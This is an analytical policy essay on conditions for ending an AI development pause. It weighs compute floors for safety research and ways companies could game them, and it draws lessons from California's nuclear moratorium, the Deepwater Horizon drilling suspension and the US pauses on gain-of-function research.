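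Suppose an experiment costs $10 million of compute and would give a company a $30 million advantage over its competitors. If the company has to publish the method, competitors can copy it, and the company loses most of the advantage while still paying the $10 million. It would therefore rather run the experiment on the unrestricted 5 percent of its compute. A safety experiment has no such advantage to lose. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* applies the same reasoning to nearly all AI research, arguing that companies would stop racing to find better algorithms if they had to share them immediately.

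The AI Futures Project would introduce the rule in stages. The floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if companies used all of it on capabilities. With advance approval, companies could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and safety researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and ensure companies published any advance in capabilities. Once the system was producing safety research without much progress in capabilities, the government would raise the floor to about 25 percent.

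A serious drawback, which the proposal acknowledges, is that a company that has to publish its experiments may avoid using its best code and newest methods in them. This makes the research less relevant to the models that matter most. Requiring companies to publish more makes the rule easier to enforce but may make the research even less relevant to frontier systems.

The AI Futures Project thinks one alternative is competitive with its own plan. Companies could keep the research private, while auditors would check that it really was safety research and estimate how much each company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor according to those gains. This would keep the research close to real systems but require the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

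The auditors would also need much better access than evaluators have usually had. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the evaluator METR, describes an assessment in which METR had to send AI companies specific questions in advance and could not simply ask them to describe their training processes in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and METR could not discuss the full material with outside experts for months. An auditor under those conditions would struggle to tell a safety experiment from a capability experiment labeled as safety work.

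Publication has a further drawback if some countries have not joined the pause, because their developers could use whatever the companies published. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* makes a very rough guess that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak if nearly all research were public, compared with 14 percent under the tightest security. Less would leak if the rule covered only safety research. The AI Futures Project limits its domestic proposal to safety research partly because full openness would make little sense for one country acting alone.

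### How large a floor and when

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can take extra compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better services. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain from the finished technology.

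In Gan's main calibration, taking compute from customers, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. The numbers depend on assumptions about how fast compute produces safety knowledge, which nobody has measured well, but they are a reason for caution about a high customer minimum, since it could put the cheapest source of safety compute off limits. In a pause, capability research has already stopped, so any compute for safety research beyond that freed capacity would have to come from customers.

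Gan's result also supports starting early, whereas the AI Futures Project wants to start with a small minimum and learn from it. It recommends a trial that reserves 5 to 20 percent of computing power for safety research. A government could do both by running the trial before a pause.

Another proposal would tie the floor to the capability of AI models. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks companies to promise that 25 percent of their compute will go to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent comes from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, which is weak evidence of how much compute alignment research needs. A distant trigger may make the promise easier to accept, but if a pause began below 205, capabilities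 would stop rising and the floor would never take effect.

### How companies could game a floor

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 10 for safety research, and a new law requires at least 25. The company relabels 8 units of existing work as safety research, such as tests of whether its coding assistant follows instructions. It then adds 7 new units and reports 25. Its reported safety research has grown by 15 units, but 8 of those are work it was already doing.

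The publication rule would deter a company from relabelling work it wanted to keep secret, but would do little about work that competitors have no interest in copying, such as blocking fraudulent accounts. Monitoring is a particularly large category of such work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August. If that overhead applied to everything the company ran, every 100 units of ordinary work would need 20 units of monitoring, which is about 17 percent of the new total. A company could then meet two-thirds of a 25 percent floor through monitoring alone. Monitoring is valuable, but a law meant to support research should count it separately.

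A regulator could also record how much compute each company used for safety before the floor was announced, and require a fixed increase over that amount. Governments use the same remedy to keep earmarked taxes from displacing existing funding. Companies could defeat it by inflating or cutting their safety work in the year that sets the baseline.

A company could reserve 25 units of compute for safety research but let researchers use only 15. If the law counted use instead of reservations, the company could fill the other 10 with pointless repeats of old experiments. Publishing the results would expose this, but only if someone read them. A company acting in good faith may also have too few researchers to use that much compute, especially in the first year. The law could let outside researchers claim any compute left unused for a month.

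A company could overstate the computing power it reserves for safety research by counting chips and setting aside its old ones. If it has 75 new chips and 25 old ones, and each new chip does four times as much work, the old chips are 25 percent of the total by number but less than 8 percent by capacity. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip type and hours used for every workload, then weight the chips to make them comparable. That would expose the substitution, although some experiments on large models may be impractical on any number of old chips.

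The size of a percentage floor also depends on which compute the law counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the capacity a developer uses differs from the capacity it owns, because some developers mostly rent. If a company with 100 units of compute moved 40 units of work serving customers to a cloud partner that sold its models, a 25 percent floor would fall from 25 units to 15. To prevent this, the law would have to count all compute that runs the company's models, whoever owns it.

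During a pause, a company could use existing models to generate training data and store it until restrictions lift. If the law required the company to serve outside customers, a friendly customer could generate the data and sell it back. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. In a pause, that ban would have to continue after training resumed, at least for data generated while training was stopped. Otherwise, the company would wait until the ban ended and use the data then.

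Safety research can raise capability even when everyone acts in good faith. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment technique that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, also made chatbots far more useful. The AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety would advance capabilities as much as devoting 5 percent to them directly. Under its proposed shares, that would double effective capability research from 5 percent of compute to 10 percent. Gan finds little downside to fixing a constant safety share before anyone knows how productive the research will be, unless the research also advances capability. A government that wanted a strict pause might therefore have to exclude the safety projects that advance capability most, even if they were promising.

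Auditors would not catch everything. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic logging method is too weak against companies that try to cheat, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than a starting floor of 5 percent, and a company that reported using 25 percent of its compute for safety research could actually be using 19 percent.

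### Donated and public compute

Requiring companies to reserve a minimum amount of compute for safety research lets researchers use it with the newest models and the engineers who understand them. But the employer still chooses the experiments, and it may not welcome the results. If a team wanted to show that its company's main product was unsafe, its requests for compute could be repeatedly refused, as Superalignment's were.

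The AI Futures Project would let companies meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. This already happens on a small scale, as METR receives model access and tokens from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. Such donations let outside researchers choose their own questions, but tokens only let them use a finished model. To retrain a model or examine its internal workings, they need its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which companies guard closely. A company that donates voluntarily can also stop after an embarrassing report. Companies might value their donations at the retail price of tokens, which can be well above what the compute costs them, so the law should count donations in units of compute.

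Publicly owned compute would give researchers the most independence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes government data centres cut off from outside networks, where companies would have to test risky models and outside scientists could study them. An AI company could not withdraw that capacity, but Congress could stop funding it, and a data centre takes time to build. A public facility would also be small by the industry's standards. A compute budget of $1 billion a year would be 2 percent of what OpenAI expected to spend in 2026. The facility would still need a law requiring companies to bring in their models, because researchers without a frontier model could study only weaker systems, however many chips they had.

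During a pause, a government could rent the hardware that companies were no longer allowed to use for training. This would be quicker than building its own, and the price might be low because so much capacity would be idle. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes a more open arrangement, in which anyone could buy compute inside the research data centres and run experiments on partly trained models. To prevent theft of the weights, the data centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, even if the thief used the whole connection.

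A law could split the computing power that a company must reserve for safety research between the company and an independent research council. Of 25 reserved units, the company might control 20 and the council 5. The council would choose outside projects and run them on the company's machines. It would need staff with security clearance and enough technical knowledge to reject weak proposals, and the company would still have to give the chosen projects access to its current models.

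## Restrictions tied to a finished task: California reactors and Gulf of Mexico drilling

Protected money and reserved computing power make preparation possible, but an exit condition can be met only if someone is able and motivated to finish the work. Two American restrictions on energy companies differed on this point. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the country had a way to dispose of their waste, and the ban is still in force. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the federal government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and told oil companies to show that they could contain another spill. It lifted the suspension in less than five months, and the first company received a new permit nine months after the suspension began.

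### A task that belonged to Washington

Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) reports that federal officials had promised an early solution to the nuclear waste problem so that utilities could start building reactors immediately. PG&E, a large California utility, hoped for ten along the coast.

The 1976 law stopped this by barring the state's Energy Commission, which licenses large power plants, from approving a new reactor until it finds that there is "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, exempts four reactors by name, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. A companion section sets a similar condition for reprocessing, which separates spent fuel into waste and reusable material.

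Even a positive finding would not lift the ban immediately. The Commission would have to report it to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days, during which either house could reject it. If the Commission then repeated the finding, the legislature would have another 100 days to cancel it by passing a law.

The legislature wrote its law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot measure that would have made California itself judge whether a disposal method was safe. Voters rejected the measure in June 1976, and the legislature's law, which required only that a federally approved method exist, took effect.

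In January 1978 the Commission told the legislature that it could not make the required finding. Three utilities asked it to reconsider. Ryan (1978), in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*, informed the federal nuclear regulator that the Commission had refused. The Commission described its January decision as advice to the legislature, not a final ruling, and promised to keep watching federal progress. It also listed milestones that might change its mind, such as federal standards for waste disposal and the opening of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, but it did not say which of these, or how many, would be enough. That same year the Commission stopped San Diego Gas & Electric from building the Sundesert plant because no approved disposal technology existed.

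### Why the courts upheld the law

PG&E and Southern California Edison sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear power. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It held that the federal government controls the safety of reactors, while states decide whether they need a power plant and can afford it. A state ban based on safety would have been invalid, but the court accepted California's explanation that it was worried about cost, since reactors with nowhere to send their waste could run out of storage space and have to close.

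The court upheld the law and noted that California had not tried to set its own standards for waste disposal, which would have intruded on federal jurisdiction. The ruling also confirmed the law's main weakness, because the state could keep its ban only by leaving the task entirely to the federal government, over which it had no authority.

The case also showed that an uncertain exit condition makes long projects risky to start. A nuclear plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, and PG&E had spent at least $10 million on one project before filing the first notice with the state. A utility would have had to risk that sum, and eventually far more, without knowing what the Commission would decide a decade later.

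The justices thought that the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which Congress had passed a few months earlier, might persuade the states to start licensing again. But the government never built the waste repository the Act called for.

Meanwhile, companies worked on better reactors. The Los Angeles Times article *PUC Chief Puts Gas-Cooled Reactors on the Back Burner* reports that in 1988 Stanley Hulett, the president of California's Public Utilities Commission, said new gas-cooled designs might one day be safe and cost-competitive. But he said the state would not license them until the country had solved its waste problem. Making a reactor safer or cheaper did not help meet that condition.

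### Changing the condition instead of meeting it

The Energy Commission has never made the finding, so opponents of the ban have tried to change the law. The California Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 2647* (2026) lists seven bills that died in that committee between 2007 and April 2026. Two would have repealed the ban, and one of those would have replaced it with new conditions on earthquake risk, cooling water and waste storage. The rest would have exempted particular plants, such as small modular reactors of up to 300 megawatts. In 2024 another committee held back a bill that proposed only a study of small reactors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026).

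Assemblymember Lisa Calderon had more success in 2026, but only after giving up most of her original plan. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) reports that her original bill would have let California approve reactor designs the federal government had licensed since 2005. An amendment shortly before the first hearing turned the bill into a study, and the governor signed it on 30 September. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) gives the Energy Commission until January 2028 to assess new reactors and recommend changes to state law, including the ban.

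The new law also lets state agencies evaluate nuclear power despite the ban. In 2021 the agencies left nuclear power out of their modelling of how California could reach 100 percent clean electricity. In the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), Calderon blames the ban for this omission. If Calderon is right, the ban discouraged officials from planning for what would happen once it ended.

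In *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, Penn (2026) finds that legislators worry less about spent fuel than they used to and more about missing their clean energy goals. They have not become more confident about a repository.

Other states have gone further and loosened or lifted their restrictions. The federal Energy Department counts 16 states that restricted new reactors from the 1970s onwards, in *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024). Some required a vote of the legislature or the public, but many barred new reactors until there was a permanent disposal site for the waste. Wisconsin's 1983 ban was to last until there was a federal plan for the waste, but the state repealed it in 2016 without such a plan, according to e-mc2.gr's *It Just Got Easier to Build Nuclear Power Plants in Wisconsin*. Kentucky changed its own requirement for permanent disposal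 the following year, and Montana and West Virginia lifted their bans in 2021 and 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors in 2023, then removed its remaining restrictions in 2025, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026).

New Jersey replaced its condition for new reactors in April 2026. Companies had needed a waste disposal method approved by the federal regulator, which Governor Mikie Sherrill said "quite literally does not exist" (Washington Examiner's *Mikie Sherrill pares back de facto New Jersey nuclear energy moratorium*). They now need only safe storage that complies with federal rules (World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*). Existing reactors already store their waste under those rules. Eight states still have long-standing bans.

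Supporters of California's law can fairly say that it has done what it was meant to do. It kept out new reactors, which would have produced more waste with nowhere to put it, and fifty years without a repository suggest that the legislators of 1976 were right to distrust federal promises. But the law has had no identifiable effect on getting a repository built.

### The drilling suspension

The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling an oil well for BP in about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico when it exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well, failed. Oil poured out for 87 days until engineers fitted a new set of valves and closed them on 15 July.

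On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month halt to new drilling in more than 500 feet of water, which stopped work on 33 wells. A federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the order on 22 June because the department had not adequately explained why the failure of one rig justified idling all the others. Several engineers had complained that the department's safety report made them appear to support the six-month halt, when they had reviewed only the report's technical recommendations.

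On 12 July Salazar issued a second order, which applied to rigs with certain kinds of blowout preventer at any water depth. He gave three reasons for stopping them: weak drilling safety, the industry's inability to contain a blown-out well, and a shortage of spill response equipment while the BP spill continued. The suspension would end on 30 November unless Salazar extended it, or sooner if the department was satisfied with progress on these problems. Companies could therefore hope to shorten it.

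At the end of September the department announced two sets of rules. One required a professional engineer to certify the design of each well's steel lining and cement, and an independent expert to verify that the blowout preventer could cut through the drill pipe in use. The other required every company to run a formal safety management programme. Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early.

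But companies still could not drill without a permit, and the department would not grant one until they had shown that they could contain a blowout. A notice of 8 November listed the evidence the department would examine. Companies had to estimate the worst possible flow from each well and identify equipment that could deal with it. This requirement had more influence on when drilling resumed than the suspension's official end date did. Oil companies and Gulf politicians complained that the government was in effect continuing the suspension.

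### The billion-dollar containment system

On 21 July, before the notice was issued and six days after BP stopped the flow, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell promised $1 billion for a containment system that could work in up to 10,000 feet of water. Its main part was a capping stack, a heavy set of valves that a ship lowers onto the damaged well to shut it. If the pressure might burst the well, the system was designed to pipe up to 100,000 barrels of oil a day to ships instead. BP joined later and contributed equipment it had used in response to its own spill.

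The companies had an interim version ready in February 2011 that could capture 60,000 barrels a day in up to 8,000 feet of water. That was close to the 62,000 barrels a day that government scientists estimated BP's well leaked at first. A successful cap would have made capture unnecessary.

Noble Energy received the first new deepwater permit on 28 February 2011, for a well it had started just before the explosion. It relied on a rival system run by Helix, a contractor whose ships had worked on the BP spill. Helix offered the service to a group of mostly smaller companies. The department had specified what the equipment must be able to do but not who had to supply it, so two groups could compete to meet the condition.

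The system cost little compared with the delay. BP had been paying about $500,000 a day to hire the Deepwater Horizon. If each of the 33 stopped wells tied up a rig at that price, the industry was losing $16.5 million a day, and 61 days of delay cost about as much as the $1 billion system. The real loss may have been lower, because some companies cancelled contracts or moved rigs abroad, or higher, because companies also lost time on wells that might have produced oil for years.

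### Whether the fast work was good enough

In January 2011 the presidential commission on the spill warned that the causes were systemic and that a similar disaster might well happen without significant reform of the industry and its regulators. The department granted Noble's permit seven weeks later. In April 2012 a follow-up group of former commissioners graded the industry's progress a C+, the administration's a B and Congress's a D.

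GAO concluded in 2012 that the department had strengthened its oversight of containment but had set no date for including containment in unannounced spill drills. That July, the regulator had Shell and the new containment company practise with a capping stack. Crews lowered it nearly 7,000 feet onto a simulated wellhead and pressurised it successfully. The exercise was much better evidence than a list of equipment, but it took place 17 months after the first permit, and the crews did not have to deal with wreckage or gushing oil.

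Improving prevention took longer. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2014 that the drill pipe had buckled inside BP's blowout preventer, so the blades punctured the pipe instead of sealing the well. The board warned that the same thing could happen on other rigs. The department did not finish its comprehensive new standards for blowout preventers until April 2016. The larger containment system was also late. Its owners had hoped to complete it in about 18 months but took until about 2015.

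Speed did reduce quality, mostly because the companies and the department put off some of the work. A company could quickly buy a capping stack and show it to a permit officer. Redesigning blowout preventers was slower and harder to check, and nobody had to finish it before drilling restarted.

### Why one task was finished

The oil companies had the engineers, the money and the legal right to build the equipment, and they would profit from using it. In California, utilities wanted the ban to end but could not lawfully build or license a repository for the country's waste. The federal government could, but it lost nothing when California refused to license a reactor, and its officials did not answer to the state. It had reasons to build the repository, including its contracts with reactor owners, but California's ban added little to them.

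The drilling permits also kept companies from leaving the work to others. If four companies built a containment system, a fifth could not drill until it joined them or found another supplier. In California, one repository would have met the condition for every utility, so even if the law had let utilities build one, each would have had a reason to wait for another to pay for it.

The Gulf test was more precise too. An official could compare the estimated flow from a well with the capacity of the equipment, although the company supplied the estimate. The Supreme Court said in 1983 that nobody yet knew how California would interpret "demonstrated". The question is still hard to answer, because the New Mexico plant takes only military waste and no US agency has approved Finland's repository. With a more precise definition, utilities would at least have known what they were waiting for, but it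 would not have given anyone in Washington a reason to hurry.

### Oil's economic weight and other explanations

Containing a well was much easier than building a nuclear waste repository. BP's contractors had already built a capping stack that worked, so the other companies could copy and improve it. A repository has to isolate waste for thousands of years, and some community has to accept it, so even a federal government that wanted to meet California's condition would have needed decades.

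The Gulf also supplied nearly a third of the oil produced in the United States. The administration estimated that the suspension would temporarily cost 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, a Democrat, held up President Obama's choice of budget director for about two months in protest. In February 2011 Feldman ordered the department to decide on five delayed permit applications within 30 days. Noble received its permit 11 days later, though the containment systems that became available that month may have influenced the timing as much as the order did. Under this much pressure, the government would probably have let drilling resume before long even if the industry had built nothing.

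The pressure explains the early end of the suspension better than it explains the $1 billion, because companies that expected lobbying alone to end the suspension could have kept their money. But they had another reason to spend it, since BP had just agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims from the spill, and any of them could have had the next one. They might well have built some kind of containment system without a suspension, though probably not as quickly.

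The amount of money at stake matters in California as well. Utilities across the country had largely stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, including in states with no ban. The two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were the first new ones built in the United States in more than 30 years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. So for most of the time the ban has been in force, few companies were losing much because of it. Once electricity demand rose, states began to drop their conditions on new reactors. Both restrictions came under economic pressure, but oil companies could respond by doing the required work, while anyone who wanted a new reactor could only ask legislators to change the law.

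### Choosing who does the work in an AI pause

A government designing an AI pause could assign each deliverable to a party that is able to finish it and would lose money if it failed. AI companies are well suited to securing data centres against theft, because they own the buildings, employ the engineers and would gain from resuming training. If each company had to pass its own security test, none could wait for a competitor to do the work. Chip makers could be assigned the monitoring equipment for chips, provided that the pause also limited their sales until the equipment was ready.

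Alignment research is a poor fit for individual permits because one company's discovery may help everyone. Suppose a research programme costs $500 million and each of five companies would gain $300 million from the end of the pause. Together they would gain $1.5 billion, but no company would pay for the programme alone. A levy could solve this by making all five contribute.

Only governments can do some tasks, such as passing a liability law or staffing an inspectorate. AI companies could only lobby for these, which would leave them in the same position as California's utilities. The problem would be worse if one country's exit condition depended on another country's work. For example, if American companies could not resume training until China had installed monitoring equipment, a Chinese government that was content with the pause could prolong it by working slowly. Each government would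 need to lose something by delaying, such as access to chips or its own right to resume training.

Even a well-chosen party will want the task declared finished with as little work as possible. In the Gulf, this incentive favoured equipment for containing a blowout over the slower work of preventing one. AI companies would probably also rather build a system for shutting down a dangerous model than find out why the model became dangerous. If the pause is meant to produce both the shutdown system and the explanation, the exit condition has to require both from the start, because the companies will have much less reason to finish the harder task once they can train again.

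## Research pauses with required policy work: risky virus studies in 2014 and 2025

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain virus studies until officials had written a policy for deciding which ones to fund. The policy took just over three years, and critics have argued ever since about whether it made anyone safer. A second suspension, in 2025, also depended on a new policy, and in mid-November 2026 some researchers were still waiting for the suspension to end.

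Scientists call this work gain-of-function research because it gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. Supporters think it helps researchers anticipate natural outbreaks and design vaccines, while critics fear that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

### The work required in 2014

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories admitted mishandling anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October, the White House paused funding for new studies that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, stopped 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, including work on MERS.

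The pause was to last until the government had completed a review and adopted a new policy. The work had five parts:

1. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, began deliberating in October 2014 and delivered its recommendations in May 2016.
2. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, assessed the risks and benefits for about $1.1 million. Its final report, of about 1,000 pages, appeared in April 2016.
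3. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held public meetings in December 2014 and March 2016.
4. The White House published guidance on 9 January 2017 describing the review that each funding department should set up.
5. The health department published its own review framework on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

This exit condition most resembled the passage of a law, one of the four kinds found in AI proposals, because anyone could check whether the policy existed. The policy work was also cheap relative to NIH's budget of about $30 billion a year, so it never depended on a new appropriation.

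NIH had a reason to finish the work, because it wanted to fund the research again, and it was able to, because it provided the advisory board's staff and paid for the assessment. The oil companies had been in a similar position. But NIH's parent department also wrote the final framework, so an organisation that wanted the pause to end had a large part in setting the conditions for ending it.

### What the new review did

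Under the 2017 framework, NIH referred the riskiest proposals to a health department panel, which weighed their risks and benefits before NIH could fund them. The panel had reviewed three projects by early 2023. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel allowed almost everything it reviewed to proceed without changes.

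The number could be low even if the review worked, because some researchers may have stopped proposing risky work when they expected a difficult review, and there may have been few such proposals to begin with. But NIH decided which proposals the panel saw, and GAO found in January 2023 that the framework did not adequately explain how to make that decision. A proposal qualified if someone could "reasonably anticipate" that it would produce a more dangerous pathogen, and officials could interpret that phrase broadly or narrowly.

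Critics also objected to the secrecy. The panel approved two influenza projects that the pause had stopped, but the public learned of this only when the journal Science reported it in February 2019. The department did not publish the panel's reasoning or the names of its members. It had therefore completed the last item on the list without fully adopting the advisory board's earlier recommendation of a transparent process with public involvement.

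The policy's scope was also disputed. It covered only federally funded research and excluded some vaccine development and the surveillance of natural viruses. Britschgi reports that NIH continued to fund gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan, China, during the pause, and that the panel never reviewed those experiments after 2017. NIH officials have maintained that the work did not meet the government's definition.

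In its assessment, Gryphon could compare the risks of different kinds of research, but it concluded that the data on human error in laboratories were too poor to predict how often accidents would cause infections. Three years would have been long enough to start collecting better data, but nothing on the list required it.

### Why finishing a policy may not reduce the risk

Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of releasing a dangerous virus, which gives a combined chance of roughly 2 percent. A government pauses the work, writes an excellent review policy, and then lifts the pause. If review halves the risk at every laboratory, the combined chance falls to 1 percent. If officials refer only three of the 20 laboratories for review, it falls only to 1.85 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on which projects reach the reviewers,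 a difference that officials would miss if they checked only whether the policy was finished.

The government has repeatedly found its own policy inadequate. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes a replacement that would have sent more studies for special review. Funding agencies would still have decided which experiments qualified. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long pressed for stricter controls, gave the replacement an A minus for clarity but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the studies under review.

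### The defence of a process

In 2014, officials promised to consult experts and the public and to adopt a policy, and they did. They did not promise a specific improvement in laboratory safety. Before the pause, the government had no general method for weighing the pandemic risk of such studies against their benefits. Scientists disagreed about both, and more research was unlikely to settle how much risk the public should accept for a better vaccine. An agreed process can at least produce a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

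It is also very hard to show that the risk of a rare disaster has fallen. If laboratories have worked for a combined n years without an accidental release, we can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly chance of one at each laboratory is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 laboratory-years without a release. Twenty laboratories would need 150 years to reach that total, and they couldn't add to it while the pause kept them closed. An exit condition based on the measured accident rate would therefore have turned the pause into a ban.

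This argument is a strong defence of making a process the condition for ending a pause. It also applies to AI, since nobody can observe enough AI catastrophes to measure how often they happen. It is a weaker defence of the 2017 framework. If the pause was meant to create a review, that review had to examine the studies that had caused the alarm, and outsiders could not tell whether it was doing so.

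### The 2025 order

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), covers research on any infectious agent or toxin, not just the three groups of viruses covered in 2014, if the research could seriously harm society and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily. The suspension would last "at least until the completion" of a replacement for the 2024 policy.

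The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions had already prepared for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect the next day.

NIH stopped considering new applications for such research within two days of the order, but the replacement policy took 441 days. The table shows the main deadlines in the order and the replacement policy.

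| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 3 August 2025 | Missed |
| Policy to replace the 2024 one | 2 September 2025 | Issued on 20 July 2026, 321 days late |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | 1 November 2025 | Officials were still planning to explore options in July 2026 |
| Independent body to review proposals | 18 October 2026 | Unclear |
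| Guidance from funding agencies | 17 November 2026 | NIH's was still pending on 16 November |

Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason for missing the September 2025 deadline. He said officials were arguing about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. NIH had let him go in August, along with another adviser who favoured tighter controls. Britschgi suggests the delay may have a simpler explanation, as the White House science office responsible for the policy was also working on AI policy.

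Whatever the reason, the science office lost nothing by being late. The suspension continued automatically, and researchers could not submit the missing policy themselves. The researchers were in much the same position as California's utilities, except that the government that had imposed the restriction could also finish the work.

### What happened to the researchers

NIH's notice *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (18 June 2025) ended support for projects that met the definition and were run by foreign organisations in countries of concern, such as China, or in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended all other projects that met the definition and gave grant holders 12 days to check their own work for any NIH had missed. The president's order had allowed agencies to make exceptions if they reported them, but NIH refused to accept requests for exceptions.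 In the earlier pause, it had exempted nearly half of the projects it initially stopped.

In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Even critics of gain-of-function research complained that the list included bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, but almost no virus projects.

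Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a well-known critic of this research, told Britschgi that NIH staff responsible for virology had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. He estimated that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu should have been on the list. His claim is an allegation, and NIH denied a separate news report that it planned to continue funding the creation of new pandemic viruses. But the process made underreporting easy because it relied heavily on researchers and their funders to identify the work they would then have to stop. As a result, a careful scientist could lose funding for a borderline tuberculosis study while riskier work by a less careful scientist stayed funded.

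The 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026, and by mid-November NIH had published nothing that would let them restart. A sixteen-month suspension takes up more than a quarter of a five-year grant. A team can't always resume where it stopped, because its junior researchers may have left for other jobs.

### The 2026 policy and its exit condition

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turns much of the suspension into a permanent ban on funding. Agencies may not support research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function work. The new review body must first examine any study that might meet the definition and advise the agency on whether it does. So only some of the suspended research may be able to restart when the suspension ends.

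Some of the new rules respond to complaints about the 2017 framework. One body will review proposals for the whole government, publish its members' names and report on its recommendations every year. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and universities must certify that the declarations are accurate. The body may randomly audit up to 25 percent of the declarations that a project is exempt. Penalties for a false declaration can include losing existing grants and up to five years without new federal funding for life sciences.

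The body is not fully independent. The agencies that fund the research will set it up, it can only advise them, and it mostly sees what researchers or agencies send it. Britschgi notes that public oversight outside the funding department would require an act of Congress. A ban on privately funded research would also require one.

The definition of risky research is still open to interpretation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accuses researchers of using "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight. But the new policy still requires a judgment about whether a study "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which a footnote says should be weighed against possible medical benefits. Lipsitch thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to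 too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports strong oversight but expects the broad categories to hinder the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

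The policy also changed the conditions for ending the suspension. Under the 2025 order, completing the policy could have been enough, but the policy keeps the suspension in place until agencies have issued their guidance and the review mechanisms exist. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the suspension will end as soon as both are ready.

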